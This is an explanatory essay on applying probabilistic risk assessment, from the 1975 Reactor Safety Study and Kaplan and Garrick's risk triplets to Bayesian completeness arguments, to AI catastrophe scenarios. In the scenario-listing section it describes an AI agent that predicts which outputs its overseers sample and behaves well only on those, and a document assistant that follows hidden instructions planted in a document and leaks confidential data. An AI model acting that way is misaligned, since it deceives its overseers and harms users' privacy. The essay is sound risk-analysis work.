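# Writing AI catastrophe risk as a set of scenarios with uncertain frequencies

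## What does it mean to describe a risk as a set of scenarios?

In probabilistic risk assessment, also called quantitative risk assessment, an analyst lists the accident scenarios that a dangerous technology could produce, then estimates how often each would occur and how much harm it would do. Engineers developed the method for nuclear power plants in the 1970s, and it has since spread to other fields. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, applies it to surgical anaesthesia, the heat shield of a spacecraft and cyberattacks. Researchers are now trying it on advanced AI, out of concern that AI could cause harm on the scale of millions of deaths. That work is "still in its infancy", according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

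Applying the method to AI requires a scenario set, which is the full list of scenarios the assessment is based on, and numbers for every scenario in it. Both requirements are easiest to understand in the example of a power plant.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The first full assessment of this kind was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually cited as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the study, which took about sixty people three years and cost about four million dollars. They had to estimate the risk because there were no past accidents to count. None of the roughly fifty commercial reactors then running in the United States had ever had an accident that released a significant amount of radioactivity.

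Politics drove the demand for numbers as much as engineering did. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) traces that demand to a 1957 government report on how bad a reactor accident could be. The report estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage but gave no firm probability, and opponents of nuclear power quoted its figures for years. In the mid-1960s the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, tried to estimate that probability. One contractor concluded that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. A second method gave figures between one in 10⁸ and one in 10¹⁶, which the regulator's staff judged useless. So when Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the commission, met Rasmussen in 1972 to discuss another attempt, he was interested but uneasy, and wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

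Rasmussen had no accident record to work from, so he broke a rare event into more common ones. We can calculate the chance of a fair coin landing heads fifty times in a row (about one in 10¹⁵) from the chance of heads on a single toss, even though nobody has seen it happen. A reactor accident can similarly be broken down into pumps that do not start, valves that stick and operators who make mistakes. Fossil-fuel plants and chemical works had years of records on many of these events.

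Analysts use two kinds of diagram for this breakdown. The first, the fault tree, works back from a failure to the combinations of causes that produce it. Bell Labs created the technique in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme, as Wellock recounts. The example in WASH-1400 starts from a loss of electric power to a reactor's safety systems. These systems need alternating current to run and direct current for the controls that switch it on, so the loss of either is enough. The tree joins the two causes with an OR gate, and their probabilities very nearly add, so if each is 0.001, power fails with a probability of about 0.002. One level down, the alternating current can come from the grid or from diesel generators on the site. Both must fail for it to be lost, so the tree joins them with an AND gate, and their probabilities multiply if the two failures are independent. For example, invented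 probabilities of 0.02 for the grid and 0.05 for the generators would give the 0.001 above. The analyst extends each branch until it ends in something that has a failure record.

An event tree runs in the other direction, forward from an initiating event through the success or failure of each barrier. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Event tree*, each path ends in either a safe recovery or damage to the reactor core. The tree below simplifies an example from the 1975 study, in which a large pipe breaks and the reactor loses its cooling water. The 0.002 probability that electric power fails comes from the fault tree. The other inputs, a pipe break once in 10,000 years and emergency cooling that fails one time in a hundred, are invented.

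| Electric power | Emergency cooling | Result | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Core stays intact | about 0.0001 |
| Works | Fails (0.01) | Core melts | 0.000001 |
| Fails (0.002) | Cannot run | Core melts | 0.0000002 |

The two barriers give three paths rather than four because emergency cooling cannot run without electricity. An analyst who missed this, and multiplied 0.002 by 0.01 as if the barriers failed independently, would estimate the frequency of the path where both barriers fail at two in a billion per year, a hundred times too low. When several barriers fail together for one shared reason, this is called a common-cause failure. Rasmussen's 1975 team, which called these "common mode" failures, spent a substantial part of its effort looking for them.

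From thousands of paths like these, the team estimated one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. It then ran 140,000 combinations of release size, weather and exposed population, and graphed how often accidents would kill ten, a hundred or a thousand people. Harsh criticism led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to withdraw its endorsement of the executive summary in 1979, but the method remained in use.

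### The triplet and the risk curve

WASH-1400 defined risk as frequency multiplied by magnitude. This works well for car accidents. Americans had about 15 million of them in 1971, and one in 300 caused a death, which gives 50,000 deaths a year, roughly the number to expect the next year too. Kaplan and Garrick thought the formula was misleading for rarer and larger accidents, so in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) they defined risk as a set of scenarios instead. Researchers have since applied this definition to AI, for instance in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025).

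They began from three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? One answer to all three is a triplet: a scenario *s*, its likelihood *p* and its consequence *x*. The risk is the set of all such answers:

R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

On this definition the risk is the whole table of scenarios, and any single figure is only a summary of it.

Each entry in the table is a category. "Pipe break" covers breaks of every size and in every position, each with slightly different damage, and nobody could list them one by one. The analyst chooses how finely to divide the categories, but they must not overlap, because the next step adds their frequencies together and an accident that fell into two categories would count twice. An event tree prevents overlap because any two paths diverge at some branch. A list written from memory may include sensible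 categories that overlap, such as "terrorists release a pathogen" and "someone uses an AI system to design a pathogen", which could both describe a single attack.

To turn the table into a picture, the analyst sorts the scenarios by severity and adds up the frequencies from the worst one backwards. Here is an invented technology with three scenarios:

| Scenario | Frequency per year | Deaths | Frequency of this many deaths or more | Expected deaths per year |
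|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 10 | 0.111 | 1 |
| B | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.011 | 10 |
| C | 0.001 | 100,000 | 0.001 | 100 |

Plotting the third and fourth columns against each other gives a descending staircase. With finer categories, the steps shrink towards a smooth line called the risk curve, which shows how often damage of a given size or greater occurs. Analysts usually draw it with logarithmic scales on both axes, because on linear scales the frequencies of rare disasters would be too close to zero to see.

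Multiplying each row's frequency by its consequence and adding the results gives an average of 111 deaths a year. But in about nine years out of ten nobody would die, and about once in a thousand years a hundred thousand people would. A machine that killed ten people eleven times a year would have almost the same average. Kaplan and Garrick objected that the product treats a rare catastrophe and a frequent mishap as the same thing. Rasmussen's team had also noticed that society minds 10,000 deaths once in 10,000 years more than one death every year, although the averages are equal. Paté-Cornell grants that the average can inform a decision maker who cares only about average losses, but it is inadequate for anyone who gives extra weight to the extremes.

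In this example, scenario C contributes 100 of the 111 expected deaths, or 90%, yet hardly anyone would have had a chance to observe it. If the estimate of its frequency is wrong by a factor of ten, the total becomes 21 if the true frequency is lower and 1,011 if it is higher. The same error in scenario A's frequency changes the total by at most nine deaths.

### Probability of frequency

Whenever people saw a risk curve, they asked how sure the analyst was of the numbers. Kaplan and Garrick found that they could not answer until they had separated two ideas that are both called "probability".

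A frequency is how often a scenario would occur per year or per trial, which is a fact about the world even if nobody knows it. A probability is a degree of belief, including belief about what a frequency is. To give degrees of belief a common scale, Kaplan and Garrick imagined a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 means the confidence you would have that a coupon drawn blindly is numbered 632 or less. You can use the same number to express your confidence about a horse race that will take place only once.

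A person asked about the next toss of a strange coin can give one number, the probability of heads. If asked what share of 10,000 tosses will come up heads, they should give a spread of values, some more believable than others. The spread contains more information, because we can average it to get the single number but can't recover it from that number.

Applied to risk, this becomes the second-level definition. The likelihood in each triplet is now a probability distribution over the scenario's frequency, φ:

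R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ(φᵢ), xᵢ⟩}

If the damage is also uncertain, it gets its own distribution. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) compared this format with two simpler ones, a bare frequency for things that repeat and a bare probability for a single event such as a mission to Mars, and judged it the most general and useful of the three. The format requires a frequency, so where nothing repeats, the analyst has to imagine taking the same course of action many times and counting how often the scenario occurs. This is much harder to imagine for a civilisation that develops advanced AI once than for a turbine.

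The frequency of scenario C might instead be any of three values. The analyst assigns a probability of 50% to the lowest, 40% to the middle one and 10% to the highest. Scenarios A and B stay the same.

| Frequency of C | Probability | 10 deaths or more | 1,000 or more | 100,000 or more | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 50% | 0.1101 | 0.0101 | 0.0001 | 21 |
| 0.001 | 40% | 0.111 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 111 |
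| 0.0055 | 10% | 0.1155 | 0.0155 | 0.0055 | 561 |

Each row is a complete risk curve, and the risk is now the family of curves together with their probabilities. The analyst can say with 90% confidence that events killing 100,000 or more people occur no more often than once in a thousand years. The average over the rows is still 111 deaths a year, but the average alone doesn't show that the figure could be 21 or 561. The curves agree to within 5% at ten deaths but differ by a factor of 55 at 100,000, so the analyst is least certain about the frequency of catastrophes.

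With hundreds of uncertain inputs, nobody can write out the rows by hand, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. They draw a random value for each input, compute the result, and repeat until the results form a distribution. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission team did this in 1975 to estimate how uncertain its system failure probabilities were.

Risk analysts distinguish two kinds of uncertainty, which Paté-Cornell explains with a die. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance and remains even when the frequency is known, as with the next throw of a die known to be fair. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, which more evidence could reduce, as with a die that may be loaded. Each row of the last table describes only aleatory uncertainty, and the spread between the rows describes epistemic uncertainty.

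The distributions have to come from somewhere. For Kaplan and Garrick the answer was Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Their example is the frequency of turbine trips (unplanned shutdowns of the turbine) at one particular plant. General knowledge of the design and the record of similar plants supply a starting distribution. The plant's own record, so many trips in so many years, then changes it:

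p(φ | E) = p(φ) × p(E | φ) / p(E)

Here E is the evidence, p(φ) is the belief before seeing it, and p(φ | E) is the belief after. A value of φ becomes more probable if it would have made the observed record likely. When records are sparse, analysts fall back on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probability judgements. Paté-Cornell calls expert opinions "both essential and controversial", and notes that some experts are unaware of what they do not know.

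Kaplan and Garrick concluded that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same family of curves, and that the result is in that sense objective. For turbine trips this is close to true in practice, since a few decades of operating data will pull most reasonable starting beliefs together. The claim is much weaker where data are nearly absent, because the result then depends mostly on the starting distribution. Bayes' theorem gives a rule for updating that distribution but not for choosing it, so two careful people who have read all the same documents may well start from different ones.

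### What an AI catastrophe is, and where the trouble starts

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets the scale of a catastrophe at "several million fatalities or severe disruption to the social and political global order". Such disruption is hard to measure in deaths, but the triplet can include both because the consequence *x* may have several components. WASH-1400 already kept early deaths, early illness, later health effects and property damage separate because there was no agreed way to convert one into another.

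An AI catastrophe is then harm on this scale caused by misuse or loss of control, two threat models that *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) takes from the earlier literature. Misuse is harm that people do deliberately with an AI system's help, such as a biological attack planned with a chatbot's advice. Some of those attacks would have happened anyway, so the numbers should reflect uplift, which is how much AI increases the number of attackers, their success or their speed. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions and can no longer be corrected. Either can supply the scenario in a triplet. For example, "A group with no laboratory training uses an AI system to make and release a pathogen, and three million people die" gives both a scenario and a consequence, but the frequency, the middle part of the triplet, is hard to fill in.

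This approach faces three difficulties, and Rasmussen's team met a version of each. One is completeness. Kaplan defined risk as the *complete* set of triplets, or at least all the important ones, and a sum over scenarios excludes the risk from any scenario missing from the list. The 1975 report concedes that there is "no way of proving" that it considered every accident sequence, though Rasmussen's team thought a serious omission unlikely. Only melted fuel could release a great deal of radioactivity, which greatly narrowed their search. Nobody has identified a similar constraint for AI catastrophes. Kaplan and Garrick's remedy was to add an "other" category for all unlisted scenarios. *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a set of lecture slides from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, classifies doubt about completeness as epistemic, along with doubt about the model and its parameters.

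The frequencies are also difficult to estimate. Rasmussen's team worked with pumps and valves that industry had used for decades, yet most of its failure rates were uncertain by a factor of 10 or 100, and a few by a factor of 1,000. For AI catastrophes, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the main parameters as contested. It finds that existing work mostly describes this uncertainty in narrative form and gives few explicit probabilities.

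The remaining difficulty is that some scenarios involve an adaptive adversary, an opponent who observes defences and changes plan in response. Many people asked Rasmussen's team to include sabotage, but the team left it out of the numbers because it could find no convincing way to estimate the probability of such acts against any target. Unlike a pipe break, sabotage might be planned around the emergency cooling system, and a terrorist with a chatbot might also plan around defences. The frequency of an attack therefore depends partly on what the defenders have done, including what they did after reading the risk assessment. In a loss-of-control scenario, the adversary may be the AI system itself.

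## How are AI catastrophe scenarios found and listed?

Researchers listing AI catastrophe scenarios have no equivalent of the reactor plans that the WASH-1400 engineers worked from, so they must choose where to begin. Some start with attackers and their targets, some with the properties of an AI system, and some with the people responsible for controlling it. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, the scenario sets published so far are not comprehensive, because they tend to cover a single domain such as cyberattacks and usually leave out part of the chain from the source of danger to the harm.

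### Combining attackers, targets and attacks

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, lists scenarios by combining actors, targets and "vectors", meaning types of attack. For cyberattacks, it takes each of these from an existing list. The actors come from RAND, an American research institute, which sorts hacking operations into five levels, from OC1 for amateurs to OC5 for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The targets are sixteen critical sectors, such as healthcare and defence, from lists published by government agencies. The vectors are seven types of attack, including phishing and malware, from a study of real incidents. Together, these give 560 combinations.

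Because 560 attacks are too many to model in detail, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, narrowed them down to nine scenarios. They merged the sectors into four groups. They also replaced the seven types with fuller sequences worked out with cybersecurity experts, because phishing, for example, is only one step of an attack. In one scenario, a group at the middle level, OC3, breaks into a small company through a flaw in internet-facing software. It steals the company's data, encrypts the originals, and demands money both to unlock the files and to keep the stolen copies private.

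This scenario passes every filter because ransomware attacks on companies are common, an OC3 group can carry them out, and AI could plausibly help. But each filter can exclude something important.

Filtering by history favours attacks that have happened often. It can discard attacks that have never happened only because nobody could carry them out, even though AI may make them possible. A strict filter would remove every catastrophe, since no cyberattack has ever killed a million people. SaferAI partly compensates by asking which previously impossible attacks might now become possible, so the attacks it adds depend on what the analysts can imagine. It gives more attacks on electrical grids or the banking system as an example.

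SaferAI filters combinations by history and plausibility before it considers how AI helps. This removes pairings such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure, which is sensible for amateurs working alone. But the exercise is meant to find out what they could do with AI, and filtering in this order can remove combinations that are plausible only with AI's help.

The filter for AI's effect keeps only scenarios in which the analysts expect noticeable uplift, so they have to guess the uplift before they model it. Murray and colleagues modelled nine scenarios and found that the AI systems of the time gave uplift in only seven, so some of the guesses were too high, at least for those systems. Other guesses may have been too low, but nobody would notice, because analysts don't model the scenarios they discard.

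SaferAI also removes near-duplicates to save work. The total will be too low unless the frequency of the remaining scenario includes the frequencies of those it replaces. The team deliberately kept a near-duplicate of the ransomware scenario, with the same attack aimed at a large company. Comparing the two shows whether AI lets the same attackers take on bigger and better-defended victims.

### Working through the properties of an AI system

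Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, wanted to get away from the short list of risks that everyone already discusses. Assessors who use their framework start from a particular AI system and work through four categories:

- **Capabilities** are what the system can do, such as planning or writing code.
- **Domain knowledge** is what it knows about dangerous subjects, such as pathogens or software flaws.
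- **Affordances** are the inputs, connections and surroundings that let it act, such as internet access.
- **Impact domains** are where harm ends up, among individuals, in society or in the biosphere.

Each category divides into groups, groups into aspects, aspects into clusters of hazards, and clusters into single hazards, making five levels. The upper levels are meant to cover everything, but the lower ones contain only examples, so assessors have to add hazards that suit the system they are assessing. Wisakanto and colleagues consider it impossible to list every way AI could cause harm. They preferred "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one, so they chose breadth over depth.

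Assessors imagine each aspect at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They consider harm from the system doing something well, such as planning an attack, and harm from doing something badly, such as misjudging the state of a power plant. In deeper assessments, they also consider pairs of aspects, because reasoning skill and cybersecurity knowledge, for example, may be more dangerous together than either is alone.

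The framework's worked example is an AI assistant that answers questions from a store of documents. The source of the risk is the assistant's capability to add outside documents to the store by itself. An attacker plants a document that contains hidden instructions, and the assistant adds it to the store. Later, the assistant retrieves the document while handling a routine question, follows the instructions and forwards confidential data to the attacker. This harms individuals' privacy and security.

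Assessors trace such a pathway both forward from the capability to what could follow, as in an event tree, and backward from the leak to what would have to happen first, as in a fault tree. The backward search may find routes that the forward one would miss, such as a stolen password, which doesn't depend on the assistant's ability to take in documents.

To estimate how likely a scenario is, assessors break it into steps. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified formula:

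P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The vertical bar means "given that". As an invented example, suppose there is a 90% chance that the assistant can take in documents unsupervised, a 10% chance that someone then exploits this within a year, and a 5% chance that the exploit causes a serious leak. The product is 0.45%. The formula fits misuse best. If an AI system causes harm without anyone misusing it, the middle factor, exploitation, has to be replaced with another.

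Assessors report which of nine likelihood bands the 0.45% falls in, because the figure itself would look more precise than it is. Most bands span a factor of ten, and this one runs from one in 1,000 to one in 100. The band gives the probability that the scenario happens within a set period, such as one or five years. It is simpler than the probability distribution over a frequency that Kaplan and Garrick called for, but it does not separate chance from ignorance.

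Severity has six levels, which also take account of money, jobs, the environment and social disruption. A fixed table combines severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. These are two of its likelihood bands:

| Severity | Deaths, at least | Risk level, 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Risk level, 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Tragic | 20 | 4 | 0 |
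| Severe | 700 | 5 | 1 |
| Devastating | 40,000 | 6 | 3 |
| Extreme | 3.5 million | 7 | 5 |
| Globally catastrophic | 500 million | 8 | 6 |

A leak that cost $15 million would fall in the lowest severity level, which starts at $10 million, so it would get a risk level of 3. Two of the table's cells contain a risk level of 6. At the bottom of their ranges, one represents 40,000 deaths with a probability of one in 1,000, and the other represents 500 million deaths with a probability of one in 10 million. Multiplying deaths by probability gives 40 and 50 expected deaths. The table therefore partly brings back the product of severity and likelihood that Kaplan and Garrick objected to, although the assessment log still records the two separately.

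### Looking for unsafe control

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an accident happens when whoever controls a system fails to keep it within safe limits. This can happen while every part works as designed, whereas engineers using traditional methods look for parts that break. STPA has been used for years in safety-critical industries. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies it to systems that contain AI. The paper uses "loss of control" broadly, to include ordinary failures of oversight as well as an AI system escaping correction.

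In one example, an intelligence agency has an AI agent read the chats of terrorism suspects and flag any bomb plot. The analysis takes four steps. The analyst first names the loss to prevent, a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard that could lead to it, an unidentified plot. The analyst then diagrams who controls what. Human overseers check samples of both flagged and unflagged chats, and can change the agent's instructions or take it out of service.

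The analyst then asks how each action available to the overseers could be unsafe. The overseers might fail to take it when it is needed, take it when it isn't, take it at the wrong time, stop it too soon, or continue it for too long. For example, they might leave a faulty agent running, withdraw it too late, or put it back into service too early.

The last step is to find out why the overseers would leave the agent running. One possibility is that the agent can predict which chats they will sample and behaves well only on those. The samples look fine, so the overseers don't stop the agent, and it misses a real plot.

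In another of their scenarios, nothing is broken. The agent learns to recognise plots from better signs than the keywords the overseers gave it, and stops relying on the keywords. The overseers notice that it no longer flags some chats containing the keywords and order it to rely on them again, which makes a missed plot more likely. An analyst looking for faulty components would have trouble finding this scenario, because the agent is doing its job well and the overseers are correcting what looks like an error.

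STPA provides the scenario and the consequence in each triplet but not the likelihood, so an analyst cannot draw a risk curve from its results. Designers use those results to set constraints on the system, for instance that the agent must not be able to predict the sampling.

Barrett and colleagues studied only a simple arrangement in which humans oversee a system already in operation. They left out interactions between several AI agents, AI systems that modify their own training, and malicious people inside or outside the system. Much of the concern about catastrophic loss of control comes from cases like these. They also left open whether the method works for AI far more capable than people. If no arrangement of overseers could control such a system, an analyst could learn from the diagram only that nobody should build it.

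### Coverage, overlap and detail

The framework of Wisakanto and colleagues has the widest coverage of the three, because it applies to attacks, accidents and slow damage to institutions. SaferAI's combinations work best when there is an attacker. SaferAI also intends its method for loss of control, but has tested it mainly on cyberattacks, where it counts harm only in dollars. STPA examines one system closely and finds little that lies outside the diagram of that system. The wide coverage of Wisakanto and colleagues' framework leaves assessors with many scenarios to choose from, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes this choice as "potentially overwhelming". Assessors decide which pathways to analyse partly by using prominent threat models from the literature, so their selection may still favour familiar risks.

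If scenarios overlap, adding them up counts some risks twice. SaferAI's combinations are separate only if the entries in each list are, and an attacker who uses phishing to deliver malware fits two of the original seven types. Wisakanto and colleagues allow overlap on purpose, because strict boundaries could hide how risks interact. Their overall result is the highest risk level of any scenario rather than a sum, so overlap doesn't inflate it. However, this also means that twenty unrelated scenarios at level 6 give the same overall result as one.

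Adding up the probabilities of catastrophe in different risk categories can count the same catastrophe twice if the categories overlap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, divides AI risk into 24 categories and acknowledges that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in two of them. The experts gave 18 of the categories at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, by late 2030 if nobody adds AI-specific safeguards. These probabilities add up to at least 1.8 expected catastrophes in five years, but nobody can say how much of that total comes from double counting.

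Specifying a scenario in detail gives experts a definite question to answer, but it can leave out similar events. SaferAI's ransomware scenario specifies that the attackers get in through internet-facing software. This excludes attacks in which the same group gets in by phishing, and none of the other eight scenarios covers ransomware attacks that start that way. A broader category, "ransomware attacks on small companies", would have included both kinds of attack.

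Leaving out routes can also make the estimate for a single scenario too low. An expert estimating the chance that a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on a general sense of how often they succeed, by any route. Suppose the analyst instead lists three independent routes, with a 10%, 8% and 7% chance of working. Each of these numbers may be easier to estimate than the total, and together they give a 23% chance that at least one route works. But if unlisted routes have a further 10% chance between them, the true figure is 31%.

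Experts who estimate small steps may also picture different attacks, so their combined numbers may not describe any real attack. SaferAI argues that broad questions avoid this problem because every expert estimates the same outcome, whatever route they imagine. That is true only if each expert considers all the routes. In the survey, experts who rated the same risk may each have had a different route in mind.

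As a compromise, SaferAI divides a scenario until an expert can estimate each step, but stops where there are data on how often a step succeeds but not on how it succeeds. It also keeps the steps broad for state hackers, whose methods are often unknown.

With so many choices to make, two competent teams can list different scenarios for one system. For the document assistant, three teams could describe the same leak in different ways. A team using SaferAI's method might list a criminal group stealing a company's data. A team using the framework of Wisakanto and colleagues might list a planted document, and a team using STPA might list overseers who leave a compromised assistant running because the answers they sample look normal.

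Teams that use the same method can also produce different scenario lists. Wisakanto and colleagues let each team using their framework fill in the lower levels and decide when it has searched enough, and they accept that the resulting risk levels may not be perfectly reproducible. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that there is no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk, and that results from different kinds are hard to compare. Kaplan and Garrick's two rational people would have to agree on a list of scenarios before they could arrive at the same risk curves.

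## Can a list of scenarios ever be complete?

Any list of scenarios is finite, while the ways a technology can go wrong may have no end. Critics of WASH-1400 concluded that no analysis of this kind deserves trust, however careful it is, because the danger lies in the scenarios nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted that every list is incomplete, and replied with their "other" category, one more triplet for everything the list leaves out:

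R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N + 1

With this residual category, the list covers every possibility by definition. Kaplan and Garrick admitted that this looks like a logical trick, but they thought it was useful. It turns the critic's worry about unknown dangers into the question of how often something in the residual category will happen. The analyst always has at least one piece of evidence about that frequency, which is that nothing in the category has happened yet. If it had, it would already be on the list. The analyst can apply Bayes' theorem to this evidence, just as they would to the record of a turbine that has never tripped.

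### The list and the true set

Under the 1981 definition the set of triplets *is* the risk, so two teams that listed different scenarios for the same AI system would be describing two different risks. *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick, 2001) describes this as harmless in practice but awkward in theory, and changes the definition. The risk now depends on a "true" set of scenarios that belongs to the problem itself, and each team's list approximates that set.

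Each scenario on a list is a set of possible courses of events. A good list is a partition, which means that its scenarios cover every possible course of events without overlapping. Two teams can divide the possibilities differently and still cover all of them. The residual category contains whatever a team's named scenarios leave out, so adding it always completes the partition. But nobody knows every possible course of events, so nobody can measure how much of the whole set falls in the residual category.

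A companion chapter, *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling (HHM) into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (2001), describes a way to group all possible risk scenarios into named sets. The analyst first lists everything that must happen for a project to succeed. Each item then gives a set of risk scenarios, those in which that item fails, and together these sets cover every way the project can fail.

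A list of failure scenarios derived from a description of success is complete only if that description is complete. Engineers can write a good description for a reactor because they know what each pump and valve is for. For advanced AI, someone could write "nobody uses the system to cause mass harm" and "the system stays under its operators' control". Failures of these two conditions cover every route to misuse and loss of control, but the categories are too broad for anyone to estimate their frequency or design safeguards against them. A more detailed description would be more useful, but its author would be more likely to forget something.

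### Four years without a catastrophe

Kaplan and Garrick gave no worked example of their Bayesian calculation, but AI provides one. In the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, no AI catastrophe has killed millions of people by any route, listed or unlisted.

Suppose unlisted catastrophes occur at random with a constant frequency of φ per year. The probability of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT). Analysts often describe their belief about such a frequency with a gamma distribution, Gamma(a, b), because it is easy to update. After k events in T years, it becomes Gamma(a + k, b + T), with mean (a + k)/(b + T). The analyst starts as if they had already seen *a* events in *b* years.

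One analyst wants to assume as little as possible and starts from Gamma(0.5, 0), a standard prior for that purpose. Another believes new technologies very rarely cause unforeseen disasters on this scale and starts from Gamma(0.5, 500). Both then update on four years with no events.

| Starting distribution | After four years | Mean frequency per year | 95% upper bound per year |
|---|---|---|---|
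| Gamma(0.5, 0) | Gamma(0.5, 4) | 0.125 | 0.48 |
| Gamma(0.5, 500) | Gamma(0.5, 504) | 0.001 | 0.004 |

The first analyst expects an unlisted catastrophe about once in eight years, and the second about once in a thousand years. Their estimates differ by a factor of 126, although both saw the same four years of evidence. That evidence lowered the second analyst's mean by less than 1%, so the estimate comes almost entirely from what the analyst assumed beforehand. It would take 500 years without a catastrophe to bring the two estimates within a factor of two of each other.

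Kaplan and Garrick might answer that these analysts don't have the same evidence, since the second is also counting centuries of experience with other technologies. But the first analyst knows about that experience too, and doubts that we can learn much about AI from it.

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the frequency without a starting distribution. If the frequency were 3/T a year, the probability of no events in T years would be e⁻³, or about 5%, so analysts treat 3/T as a 95% upper bound. Four years without an event gives a bound of 0.75 a year, which is higher than almost anyone's estimate. A bound of one in 10,000 a year would require about 30,000 years without an event.

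Nuclear engineers can combine data from many reactors, so 400 reactors running for 75 years provide 30,000 reactor-years of experience. But a catastrophe that kills millions happens to the world as a whole, and there is only one world to observe. Counting every deployed AI system as a separate trial would overstate the evidence, because copies of one model share its flaws. A million copies running for a year provide much less evidence than a million independent systems would.

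### What the residual category lacks

To complete the triplet, the residual category needs a consequence as well as a frequency, and Kaplan and Garrick did not explain how to choose one. In the example of the invented technology, scenarios A, B and C together killed an average of 111 people a year. Suppose its residual category has a frequency of one in a thousand a year. The category adds 0.01 deaths a year to the average if unlisted accidents kill ten people each, but 1,000 if they kill a million each, which is about nine times the total from the three listed scenarios.

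The analyst could split the category by severity, with one row for unlisted accidents that kill dozens of people, another for thousands and another for millions. Each row would then have a place on the risk curve, but it would also need its own frequency, and the row for millions has the least evidence to base one on.

The calculation also assumed a constant frequency, which is implausible for AI. Suppose instead that the frequency doubles every year as systems become more capable and more widely used. Then the frequencies in the past four years, starting with the most recent, were a half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of next year's. Together, those years provide as much evidence as 0.94 of a year at next year's frequency. The first analyst's mean for next year rises from 0.125 to 0.53.

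Even assuming a steady trend may be too optimistic. Derbyshire (2026) draws on the economist G. L. S. Shackle's idea that some decisions destroy the existing set of possibilities and create a new one. Releasing an AI system that can do things no earlier system could may be such a decision. A record of few or no incidents with earlier systems would then be evidence about a set of scenarios that no longer exists.

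Anyone can make a list logically complete by adding a row for "everything else", so this kind of completeness is of little use to a decision maker. Specialists in nuclear waste have looked for a more useful standard, because they have to judge whether a repository will stay safe for up to a million years. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2018), in *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories*, distinguish completeness, which means covering everything, from comprehensiveness, which means covering enough to reach a verdict on safety. They apply the distinction both to identifying the factors that affect a repository, such as groundwater flow and the climate, and to combining the possible states of those factors into scenarios.

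The second task can be done completely, given enough computing power, because a computer can run through every combination of known factors. But it can't supply a factor nobody has identified. Experts usually identify factors in workshops, and Tosoni and colleagues note that many workshop methods favour consensus over diversity, which makes it harder to get an unusual idea onto the list.

*Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis*, a set of slides, defines a scenario set as comprehensive if the remaining uncertainty about the risk is small enough to decide whether the system is safe. The standard then depends on the decision, which seems right. But the AI scenarios fail this test on the figures above. If a government would tolerate an unlisted catastrophe once in a hundred years, the first analyst's mean is more than twelve times too high, while the second analyst's upper bound is well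 below that limit. If it would tolerate only one in 10,000 years, neither analyst can call AI safe.

### Whether incompleteness can favour one option

Kaplan and Garrick had another answer to their critic, who wanted to conclude that nobody should build reactors. The alternatives to reactors also carry risks, and the list of those risks is incomplete too. Incompleteness "applies to all branches" of the decision, they argued, so it can't be a reason to choose one over another.

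Every option does have a residual category, but the categories need not be the same size. Suppose a government is deciding whether to allow a new kind of AI system or keep to an older kind with a longer record. The new system has better safeguards against every listed scenario. All the frequencies here are invented:

| Option | Listed catastrophes per year | Unlisted catastrophes per year | Total per year |
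|---|---|---|---|
| New system | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.0052 |
| Older system | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 |

On the listed scenarios alone, the new system is the safer choice. With the residual categories included, it is almost nine times as dangerous.

Kaplan and Garrick's own method will often produce differences like this. If a long record without surprises is evidence that the residual category is small, then a technology with a short record should usually have a larger one. So they can't easily also claim that the category never favours the option with more experience.

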